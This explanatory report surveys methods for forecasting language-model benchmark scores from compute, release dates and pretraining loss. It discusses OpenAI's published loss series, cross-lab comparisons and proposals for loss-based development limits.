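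| Model | Compute (10²² FLOP) | Calculated loss (nats) | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | 7.1 | 2.06 | 27.0% | 76.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 6.3 | 2.03 | 27.8% | 78.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 7.2 | 2.08 | 41.8% | 71.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 8.4 | 2.02 | 43.8% | 77.7% |
| Llama-13B | 7.8 | 2.02 | 47.6% | 80.9% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 5.8 | 2.05 | 56.5% | 71.6% |

The calculated losses differ by at most about 0.06 nats, but MMLU scores range from near chance to 57%. Qwen1.5-4B has the highest MMLU score and the lowest HellaSwag score, so moving it along the horizontal axis to improve one forecast would make the other worse.

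### Several dimensions of ability

Ruan and colleagues deal with such differences by giving each model several measures of ability and each family its own relation between ability and compute. A family is a set of models of different sizes from one developer and recipe, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval.

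Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on. The first component is roughly an average of all the benchmarks and explains nearly 80% of the variation. The second gives most weight to mathematics and code, and the third mainly to programming. Together the three explain about 97%. The method then has two links:

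S = θ_f log C + ν_f

score = σ(β · S + α)

S is a model's list of three component values, C is its training compute, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. The constants θ_f and ν_f describe how efficiently family f turns compute into ability. The constants β and α depend on the benchmark being predicted and are the same for all families.

The second link did well in tests. Ruan and colleagues fitted it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B, then used it to predict the other 30 models' scores on four BIG-Bench tasks. Wei and colleagues had described these tasks, which included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, as emergent. For the two arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues cut the compute limit to a quarter and left out GSM8K, since the prediction would otherwise have been trivial. Forecasts from the component values were much more accurate than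 forecasts from compute. They published their formulas in May 2024, and that September they found that the formulas also accurately predicted the scores of 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The same approach predicted how much step-by-step reasoning would raise GSM8K scores in stronger models.

They also predicted how well models would do as agents, which take many actions in a row to complete a task. The formula was fitted to weaker models, and its predictions were close to the actual scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection of agent tasks and of GPT-4 on another. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because it covers only one or two held-out models per collection.

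Evidence for the first link is weaker. Within each family, the first component rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9). But many families have only three or four models, and three points with random heights would give an R² above 0.9 about a fifth of the time. The result is more convincing for OPT and Pythia, which have eight sizes each.

This difference between the links explains why the method predicts one benchmark from others better than it predicts a new family's scores from compute. To use the second link, a researcher needs a finished model and its scores on the standard benchmarks. Those scores already reflect the data and training methods, so the researcher doesn't need to know them. To go from compute to a score, the researcher also needs θ_f and ν_f, which requires first testing at least two models from the new family. A company's next recipe may have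 different values of θ_f and ν_f, which the formula doesn't predict.

Microsoft's phi-1.5 shows how far one model family can depart from the others. Its training used 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a seventieth of Llama-2-7B's compute, yet both models score 44% on MMLU. Phi-1.5 scores 34% on HumanEval against 13% for Llama-2-7B, but only 64% on HellaSwag against 78%. Its developers trained it on synthetic text, and the FLOP total excludes the compute used to generate that text. A prediction from compute alone would have badly underestimated its MMLU score, but its HumanEval and HellaSwag scores would at least have shown that it was unusual.

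In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) measured this advantage on 38 models and six benchmarks. They fitted S-curves to older models and predicted the scores of newer ones. The root-mean-square error was 6.8 points when the predictor was the first principal component of the other benchmarks, 10.2 points when it was scaled compute, and 14.6 points when it was the release date.

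Benchmark scores may also predict one another because of contamination. If a developer trains a model on material that resembles several tests, the model's scores on all of them may rise together. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for contamination or for differences in efficiency within a model family.

### The best scores attainable at a given compute

Most models have gone through post-training, which adds further variation to their scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates how high scores reach at a given pretraining compute, instead of the average score. Its capability boundary is a curve meant to lie above the scores of 98% of post-trained models at each level of compute.

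Zhang and colleagues fit an S-curve with a lopsided penalty known as the pinball loss. A model that scores 10 points above the curve adds 9.8 to the penalty, but one that scores 10 points below adds only 0.2, which pushes the curve up towards the best models. They prefer this to a curve through the maximum scores because a single odd model can set the maximum. For example, Benchmaxx, a model built on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, scored 48% on a set of hard mathematics problems, while the next best model with the same base scored 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate how Benchmaxx got that score.

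Most of the data come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that tested thousands of open-weight models the same way until March 2025. Zhang and colleagues used about 5,000 existing results and added about 2,000 evaluations of their own. They report 2,400 new models, but their breakdown by base model adds up to 1,346. They divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the others lasting three months each. They fitted a boundary to the models in each of the first three periods and tested it on the models in the next period.

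| Benchmark | Content | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP | Movement over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% | Some rise |
| BBH | Hard BIG-Bench tasks | 70.0% | Little |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 56.3% | Little |
| MATH Lvl 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 53.9% | Clear rise |
| MUSR | Reasoning in several steps | 53.5% | Little |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions | 42.4% | Little |

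For the four benchmarks with little movement, the share of newer models below the old boundary was within 2 points of the intended 98%. This is a weak test, because a boundary drawn far too high would have 100% of models below it and still be only 2 points off. The pinball loss penalises such a boundary by only 0.02 for each point of distance. Across all six benchmarks, the S-curve's average calibration error in the next period was 2.2 points, and a flat line that ignored compute did only moderately worse by this measure, at 3.6 points.

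The tests also covered only short steps in time and no extrapolation in compute, because Zhang and colleagues compared each pair of periods only where their ranges of compute overlapped. The thousands of models provide far fewer independent values of compute, because every fine-tuned version of a base model has the same pretraining compute. Only 26 base models account for at least ten leaderboard entries in any one period, and Llama 3 8B alone accounts for 197 entries in the last period.

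The new evaluations test the leaderboard boundaries over a longer period because they include models released up to March 2026. The boundaries still lay above the best new scores on nearly every benchmark, but several models exceeded the boundary on MATH Lvl 5. On that benchmark, the boundary had risen mainly among models with high compute.

A second analysis used parameter counts in place of compute. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the estimated boundary on MATH Lvl 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, and the boundary on MMLU-Pro rose from 15% to 52%. Newer models of the same size usually train on more text, so part of both increases is due to more training compute. This may be why the MMLU-Pro boundary changes so much here and so little when plotted against compute.

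Base models were already near the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Lvl 5 and IFEval, which suggests that post-training matters most where the boundary moved. Zhang and colleagues also looked at the commercial models whose compute they could obtain. They found that scores on GPQA's hardest subset rose with compute, but scores on MATH Lvl 5 and on a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics competition, showed no such pattern.

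A boundary of 54% on MATH Lvl 5 at 10²⁴ FLOP is set so that about 98% of models at that compute score below it, so it does not predict a particular model's score. It is more useful for ruling out a target as too ambitious, but on mathematics it has gone out of date too quickly even for that.

### Forecasts from release dates

Outsiders usually don't know the training compute of leading commercial models. Pimpale and colleagues avoid this problem by forecasting benchmark scores from release dates. They fit a straight line from release date to the Elo ratings of frontier models, then an S-curve from Elo to the benchmark score. A model counts as frontier if no earlier model did better. The Elo ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. As in chess, a model gains more by beating a highly rated opponent.

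They compared this with five other routes on the 38 leaderboard models. The figures are root-mean-square errors in percentage points, for frontier models only.

| Starting point | Direct | By way of Elo | By way of the first principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was the worst single predictor in the earlier comparison, which included all 38 models, because developers release weak small models and strong large ones in the same month. Among frontier models, however, later releases are nearly always better. These errors were measured on few models and over test periods as short as two months, so the ranking of the six routes is uncertain.

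Pimpale and colleagues chose to forecast through Elo ratings because these were public for almost all leading models. They tested 17 models with a simple agent that had a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and could send at most 50 messages. The low forecasts below assume this agent. The high forecasts also draw on the best results from public leaderboards, where developers had tuned their agents to the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks with the simple agent and 62.2% with the best public one.

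| Benchmark | Low forecast for January 2026 | High forecast for January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity exercises) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, expert baseline = 1) | 0.73 | none |

In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5, about 6 points below the high forecast. The forecast was fairly good, since the method's typical error in back-tests was 9.5 points. It implied a rise of 25 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 62.2%, and the actual rise was 19. Pimpale and colleagues had expected any error to be an underestimate, because their method did not account for models that reason at length before answering.

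One benchmark is too few to validate the method. Anthropic's figure doesn't test the low forecast, because that would require a run with the same simple agent. The Cybench and RE-Bench forecasts also depend on the agent, so a fair check would have to repeat the original test conditions. The RE-Bench forecast would be hard to disprove even then, because its 95% interval for the date when agents reach the expert baseline ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

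### How accurately outsiders know training compute

The other fits need a compute figure for every model. If a developer publishes N and D, 6ND gives a good approximation. Otherwise, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the organisation fills in its database, the usual substitute is to multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chips' maximum speed and the share of that speed they achieved in practice. OpenAI stated that its image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 days on a V100 chip. At 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 30%, this comes to

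2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Large training runs typically achieve 30% to 50%, and using 50% would give 1.35 × 10²² instead. The uncertainty is much larger when a company discloses neither the chips nor the training time.

Epoch AI labels the compute estimates in *AI Models*, its database of more than 3,500 machine learning models, by how uncertain they are. The database's guide defines the labels as 90% intervals that extend a factor of 3 either way for "confident" entries, 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". The interval for a speculative entry therefore spans nearly a thousandfold. GPT-4 is labelled speculative because Epoch relied on second-hand reports of its hardware and training time.

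Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter model was trained with ten times the compute of the 7-billion-parameter one and scored 70% on MMLU, compared with 44%. In that range, a tenfold error in a model's estimated compute shifts its forecast score by 26 points.

Errors in the compute estimates also make the fitted curve too flat, because they spread the models out along the compute axis. Suppose the models' true compute has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and the errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale. A fitted straight line would then have 92% of the true slope if every entry were "confident", 73% if every entry were "likely", and 55% if every entry were "speculative".

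Epoch AI infers the training compute of some models from their benchmark scores. It fits S-curves to models with known compute, then reads off the compute that would normally produce the scores of a model whose compute is undisclosed. This is reasonable for a rough figure, but a study of how scores depend on compute can't use these estimates, because they already assume a relationship between the two. Epoch marks these entries and warns researchers to exclude them from such studies.

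A compute figure for a closed frontier model of 2026 is likely to be speculative unless the developer has disclosed the hardware or the numbers of parameters and tokens. Epoch's database accepts figures based on leaks and partial information, but such a figure shouldn't be used to decide whether a company's model lies above or below a trend. By early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues had already given up using compute in their agent forecasts because it was no longer public for most frontier models.

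Compute figures may also leave out training done after pretraining. Epoch records fine-tuning compute separately from training compute, Ruan and colleagues leave out instruction tuning because it normally uses little data, and Pimpale and colleagues count only pretraining. Two models with the same pretraining can therefore appear at the same point on the compute axis even if one developer used far more compute for reinforcement learning.

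### Compute, calendar time and better methods

Even with perfect compute figures, a fit would be hard to interpret, because frontier models have grown larger over the same years that training methods have improved, and both changes raise scores. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute of large training runs doubles about every 9 months, which is a tenfold increase every 2.5 years. If all the models in a study followed this trend exactly, a fit could not distinguish between the following three cases. The numbers are invented and apply to the middle of a benchmark's curve, where it is nearly straight.

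| Points gained from ten times the compute | Points gained per year from better methods | Slope in a fit to compute (points per tenfold) | Slope in a fit to dates (points per year) | Points gained per year if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| 0 | 8 | 20 | 8 | 8 |

All three give equally good forecasts as long as compute and methods keep advancing together. Their forecasts differ when either compute or methods change pace, or when estimating what a company would gain by spending ten times as much on compute today. A forecast from release dates has the same weakness as one from compute, because its slope also combines the effects of more compute and better methods, but measures them per year instead of per unit of compute.

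Real models don't follow the trend exactly, which gives researchers some room to separate the causes. Zhang and colleagues, for example, compare models from different periods that used the same compute. If the boundary rises at fixed compute, something other than pretraining compute must have improved, but the fit doesn't show whether it was better data, better post-training or more training on the test task.

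The other way is to compare models of different sizes within a family. They are usually released at about the same time and share most of their recipe, so the slope is closer to the effect of compute alone. Even these slopes are hard to apply to other families. Llama 2 gained 26 points on MMLU from ten times the compute, whereas Qwen1.5-72B, with 7.7 times the compute of Qwen1.5-7B, scored only 15 points higher. The smaller Qwen model already scored 62%, where an S-curve would normally begin to flatten, and the two developers also used different data. Two families are too few to tell how much of the difference is due to each factor.

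## Loss measured on the same text for different laboratories' models

Statistical fits across laboratories need every model's training compute, which companies have mostly stopped publishing. If every company reported its models' losses on the same text, outsiders could see which model predicts that text best without knowing its training compute. Researchers can already make this comparison for open-weight models, and in November 2026 OpenAI published a series of losses for its closed models.

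### What a fair comparison requires

The test text has to be new to every model. A developer can search its own training data for the text but not a competitor's, so testers use private documents or documents published after the newest model's training cutoff. They also need each base model's probabilities, because post-training changes the probabilities a model gives to ordinary text.

Unless the models share a tokenizer, testers must also convert losses to bits per byte. Davidmanheim (2026) warns in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes Anthropic's loss per token lower. If Anthropic's tokens were 20% shorter on average, an Anthropic model that predicted a text exactly as well as an OpenAI model with a loss of 0.80 would have a loss of 0.64. That gap is larger than the improvement OpenAI reports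 from GPT-4 to its recent models.

Measured losses can be wrong even when the models are scored on the same text and the results are converted correctly. The startup Magic compared its own base models with four open-weight ones and found that some standard programs for running models returned faulty probabilities. It checked the figures with two such programs and asked an outside company, Fireworks, to confirm them. Models can also learn the quirks of the software that extracted their training text from PDFs and web pages, so Magic prepared its test documents with a different extraction program from the one it had used for training.

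### Open base models on shared text

Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) gives losses on code, research papers and mathematics for the base models of DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and NVIDIA (which makes Nemotron). The code comes from Magic's own codebase and from private repositories it acquired from other startups. The papers are recent and have few citations. For the mathematics text, Magic had another model, Kimi K3, write step-by-step solutions to private problems, and kept the correct ones. Magic measures loss in bits per byte and calculates training compute as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens.

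| Base model | Compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Private code | Research papers | Mathematics solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.55 | 0.206 | 0.415 | 0.710 |
| Kimi K2 | 2.95 | 0.205 | 0.421 | 0.695 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 6.60 | 0.203 | 0.406 | 0.619 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.67 | 0.202 | 0.404 | 0.678 |
| Magic V5, smaller run | 0.158 | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.647 |
| Magic V5, larger run | 1.63 | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.587 |

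Among the four open-weight models, more training compute goes with lower loss on code, as it would if all the companies followed one scaling law. On mathematics, however, Nemotron 3 Ultra has a clearly lower loss than DeepSeek V4 Pro despite using about two-thirds of the compute. Magic's smaller run matches DeepSeek V4 Pro on code with about a sixtieth of the compute, so a scaling law fitted to the other companies' models would have predicted a far higher loss than it achieved.

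The size of Magic's advantage depends on the text. From its fitted curves, Magic calculates that its recipe needs 48 times less compute than DeepSeek's to match V4 Pro on code, 21 times less on mathematics papers and 127 times less on the mathematics solutions. A single figure for one laboratory's lead over another therefore means little without a description of the text. Magic also says Nemotron beats DeepSeek V4 Pro in every case, but the losses Magic published show this only for the mathematics solutions and for computer science papers.

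Magic reported these results itself, on texts that it chose and that nobody else can test. It removed test documents that overlapped with its own training data but couldn't do the same for its competitors' training data. Any such overlap would lower the competitors' losses and make Magic's advantage look smaller than it is.

Magic also tested finished models on 400 private competition mathematics problems. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 65% and Nemotron 3 only 27%, although Nemotron had the lower loss on mathematics. Magic suspects that Nemotron's post-training was weaker. Of the two models trained with Magic's own recipe, the larger had the lower loss on mathematics and also the higher score. After a short period of reinforcement learning, it solved 72% of the problems, and the smaller model solved 31%.

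### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He argues that loss is the best measure of progress in pretraining and reports it for the company's base models, starting with GPT-3.5. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's internal code. The last column of the table uses each loss to calculate the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the actual next tokens.

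| Model | Loss (nats per token) | Abilities Pachocki associates with it | Probability of the actual token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Productive step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| Unnamed recent model | about 0.76 | Solutions to open mathematics problems | 47% |

OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year, and Pachocki writes that it began getting groundbreaking results after switching to the model with a loss of about 0.76. He writes that new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared at losses below 0.8.

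He also says it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these losses. The series therefore records which abilities appeared at which loss, and OpenAI had no formula for predicting them. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. This forecast is hard to test because almost any impressive new ability would seem to confirm it.

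The series has long flat stretches. As thezvi points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, and GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2.

Benchmark scores rose greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-5, released four months before GPT-5.2, at 150. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports scores of 92.4% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and 100% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. A forecaster who knew only the losses would have expected GPT-5.2 to do about as well as GPT-4. The newsletter concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move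 to reasoning models.

The horizontal axis of OpenAI's chart shows the date when the company released or evaluated each model. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. Without compute figures, nobody outside OpenAI can fit a scaling law to the series or tell whether the steep improvement in 2026 came from using more compute with an old recipe or from a new recipe that reaches lower loss with the same compute. Pachocki attributes the improvement mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and says that automation of research by AI played a smaller part, so both explanations are probably partly right.

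Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses of loss as a shared measure. Laboratories use different test texts and data mixtures, loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about, it doesn't reflect progress made outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

### Objections to the series

The newsletter thezvi relays a concern that the published losses may not correct for a change of tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, which has about 100,000 tokens, and OpenAI switched to o200k, which has about twice as many, for GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary generally contains longer tokens. If o200k's tokens covered 5% more text on average, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 per token instead of 0.91.

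This error would hide progress, so GPT-5.2 could predict better than GPT-4 even though their losses look similar, and the tokenizer could cause part of the flat stretch. But the switch to o200k can't explain the later fall below 0.8, because longer tokens raise the loss.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written about AI scaling, objects to the use of code. According to Ivanov, who studies open-weight models, Ord argues that developers now train their models with more emphasis on code, so loss on code would fall even if the models improved less at everything else. Brandfonbrener and colleagues support the general point with controlled experiments, which found that a model's loss on code depends heavily on how much code it has trained on. Pachocki accepts a version of the objection for GPT-2 and GPT-3. He says their training data makes their loss on code a poor guide to their general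 abilities. He chose code because OpenAI relies most on loss on code in its own work.

Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight base models on three datasets each of web text, code and miscellaneous material. The average losses on the three kinds were strongly correlated, and using code instead of web text hardly changed his conclusions. But his models underlie reasoning systems released between January 2025 and July 2026, when developers already cared a great deal about code. His result is therefore weak evidence about the change from GPT-3.5 to the models of 2026, over which a growing share of code would matter most.

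Ord also suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. The newsletter describes this as unlikely but possible, since OpenAI has acknowledged that the test text is small. All the models predict the same text, so random error is probably not the main danger. Unusually difficult files would raise every model's loss but change the differences between models much less. A small sample of one company's code could still be unrepresentative in a way that favours newer models. For example, it may use programming libraries that became popular only recently, or include code that earlier OpenAI models helped to write. Publishing losses on several other texts would show whether the curve keeps the same shape.

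### Microsoft's figure and the proposed limits

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. He doesn't specify the first limit or its date.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, soon reported a loss of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test text, which he described as "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*, adds that Suleyman gave 0.878 for the older MAI-1 Base.

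Few other companies could make this comparison, because it depends on a shared tokenizer and on OpenAI's permission to use its private code. Sharing the code more widely would make the test less reliable, because each company that holds it could train on it, by accident or on purpose, and outsiders would have to trust that none had. Independent testers could keep the text secret and run the models themselves, but the companies would have to let them see the probabilities their base models assign to it. Microsoft already uses a more general method for some comparisons. *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* charts bits per byte for several base models on code, question answering, science and mathematics.

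Faisal also relays a Business Insider report that Suleyman told employees the new model outperforms the one behind GPT-5.6 with about a quarter of the training compute. Nobody has independently verified this claim. "In the same ballpark" is too vague to test it, because a fourfold difference in compute can correspond to quite a small difference in loss. In Magic's two runs, about ten times the compute reduced loss on code by 4%. At that rate, four times the compute would reduce it by about 2.4%, or 0.02 nats from a loss of 0.819. If MAI-2 Base were 0.02 nats worse than OpenAI's model, most people would still call the two close, but the claimed efficiency advantage would disappear.

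Other companies have said less about their own models. According to thezvi, Anthropic is in a quiet period until 14 December following its stock market listing, and publishing its models' losses now could bring legal risk. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that Google DeepMind researchers say a low score doesn't prove accuracy. This is true, since a model trained on a common mistake will predict it well, but it doesn't help compare Google's base models with OpenAI's.

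A METR employee writing as Tenobrus noted, in a comment quoted by thezvi, that a limit on loss would have an advantage over a limit on compute, because much recent progress may come from using compute more efficiently, which lowers loss without changing the amount of compute used. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a simple version of the loss limit good but weaker than other ways to slow development, partly because developers could manipulate the measure.

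They and Ivanov both give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A developer could also raise the loss without making it infinite. If one token in a thousand contained a Z and the model gave each of them a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, its average loss would rise by 0.1 nats. This trick is easy to spot in the losses on separate tokens, but not from an average alone. So far companies have had reason to make their models' losses as low as possible, but a limit would give them a reason to report higher ones.

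### How much models improve at the same loss

The idea that loss tracks ability across laboratories is older than OpenAI's proposal. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), written before reasoning models became common, Huang, Zhang and colleagues found that public models' average benchmark scores rose almost linearly as the models got better at compressing text related to the abilities tested. A model that predicts a text better can compress it into fewer bits. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5.2 suggests that the relation now changes over time, and Ivanov tried to measure how fast in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*.

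His outcome measure is the ECI. Epoch AI gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness s, and chooses the values that best fit all the known scores using the S-curve

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(C − D)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1. The expected score is 27% for a model with an ability of 130, 50% for one at 140, and 73% for one at 150. On a harder benchmark, with a difficulty of 160 and the same steepness, the model at 150 would be expected to score 27%. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, Epoch can place two models on the same scale even if no single benchmark suits both. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, and any flaws in the benchmarks, including contamination, also affect the index.

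Ivanov took every reasoning model for which he could find both an ECI score and a downloadable base model. He left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it didn't fit on his machine. The remaining 19 models have 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and their developers released them between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the loss of each base model on text from after all the models' knowledge cutoffs, adjusted it for the tokenizer, and fitted

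ECI = a − b × loss + 6.9 × release date in years

where a and b are constants. The formula explained 90% of the variation in ECI (R² = 0.90). If two of these models have equally good base models and one came out a year later, the formula gives the later one an extra 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0.

Using Epoch's method for measuring trends, Ivanov estimated that the best open-weight models had improved by 13.3 ECI points a year since reasoning models appeared, with a 90% interval of 11.6 to 14.9. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, and he puts the 95% interval at 35% to 75%. About half the speed of progress would therefore remain if base models stopped getting better at prediction. The ratio doesn't depend on the size of an ECI unit, since changing the unit would multiply both rates by the same number.

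OpenAI's models allow a rough check of Ivanov's interval. If GPT-5.2 was at least as capable as GPT-5, it gained at least 24 points over GPT-4 in about 2.75 years, or nearly 9 points a year, with almost no change in published loss. That rate is close to the top of the interval. But this compares only one pair of models, and the tokenizer may have hidden some improvement in the base model.

An R² of 0.90 is less impressive than it sounds with only 19 models. The models vary widely in size, and large models usually have both lower losses and higher scores, so almost any sensible measure of size would explain much of the variation. Ivanov fitted the formula to all the models, so the R² doesn't show how well it would predict a new one. Several models may also come from one developer and share its methods, which would make the evidence less independent than 19 separately developed models would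 provide. The estimate changed more when he used only one laboratory's models, although 52% was still within the error bars.

Newer models also tend to have lower losses, so it is hard to separate the effects of loss and release date. If loss on the test text measures a base model's quality imperfectly, some of the progress in pretraining will be counted as an effect of release date, making 6.9 too high. But the newest models have trained on text closer in time to the test documents, so they may predict recent names and events better without being more capable. Their losses would then be too low for their ability, and 6.9 would be an underestimate.

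The release date is a proxy for every change over those 18 months that doesn't show up in the loss. Ivanov's data can't show how much of the gain came from better post-training and how much from training on the test task. The same is true of the rise in mathematics scores at fixed compute that Zhang and colleagues found.

Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if his result carries over to the leading closed models, which he considers far from certain. The 6.9 points a year come from a period when companies were free to improve both pretraining and post-training. Under a limit, they might move researchers and computers from pretraining to post-training and gain more than that, or they might find that post-training yields less and less without better base models. Data from that period can't show which would happen.

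## Tests of post-training, evaluation procedure and leaked questions

Ivanov's formula puts everything that raises scores at a fixed loss into a single term for the release date. Separating the causes requires changing the post-training, the test procedure or the exposure to test questions while keeping pretraining the same. Researchers have done this several times with open models. For the leading closed models, most of the evidence comes from pairs of published results that happen to differ almost only in one of these factors.

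### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT generation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 broke this pattern and very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year. The exact amounts are uncertain. The estimate covers only the final training run, and GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included.

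OpenAI reported these scores when it launched the two models:

| Benchmark | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 71.4% | 85.7% |
| MMMU (university-level questions with images) | 74.4% | 84.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 38.0% | 74.9% |

A forecaster who knew only the training compute would have expected GPT-5 to score slightly lower on all three.

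Epoch AI attributes the improvement to post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New reinforcement learning methods then produced reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. Epoch roughly estimates that these methods give the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. By that estimate, a developer could spend $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training to match a model that cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. The saving varies by benchmark, and Epoch had little data to estimate it from.

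OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks this would have taken more time, experiments and post-training data than the company had while competitors were catching up. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also cites a shortage of chips. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a training run continuing the hundredfold trend would have needed at least 200,000 of them.

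GPT-5's success doesn't mean that pretraining had stopped working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow fitted a trend to the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024 and used it to predict the benefit of ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 matched or beat the prediction. Applying Meta's scaling trend to an OpenAI model is risky, but the result suggests that GPT-4.5 disappointed people mainly because cheaper methods had overtaken it.

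The comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 does not isolate the effect of post-training either, because the two models may have different base models and certainly use different amounts of compute per answer. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified without step-by-step reasoning. That is 14.8 points above GPT-4.5, and reasoning adds another 22.1 points, for a total gap of 36.9. Better pretraining data could account for some of the 14.8 points.

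Pretraining compute alone also describes new models less and less well. Epoch cites an estimate that developers can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would grow from 1% to 100% of a fixed pretraining budget in eight months. Epoch doesn't expect such growth to last much longer than a year, but a year is enough to make models with equal pretraining compute very different.

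### A scaling curve for reinforcement learning

If post-training matters this much, forecasters need a scaling law for it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for one in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. The model attempts a mathematics problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and the training algorithm makes the successful attempts more probable. The researchers fitted the pass rate R to the compute C spent on this training with

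R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R₀ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the steepness. Suppose R₀ is 25%, A is 61% and B is 2. (The last two are close to values that Khatri and colleagues measured, and the first is invented.)

| Compute relative to C_mid | Share of the possible gain | Pass rate |
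|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 43% |
| 2 | 80% | 54% |
| 4 | 94% | 59% |

The first two doublings add about 11 points each and the third adds 5. When a company reports log-linear gains from reinforcement learning, as Microsoft AI does, its measurements may cover only the middle part of such a curve.

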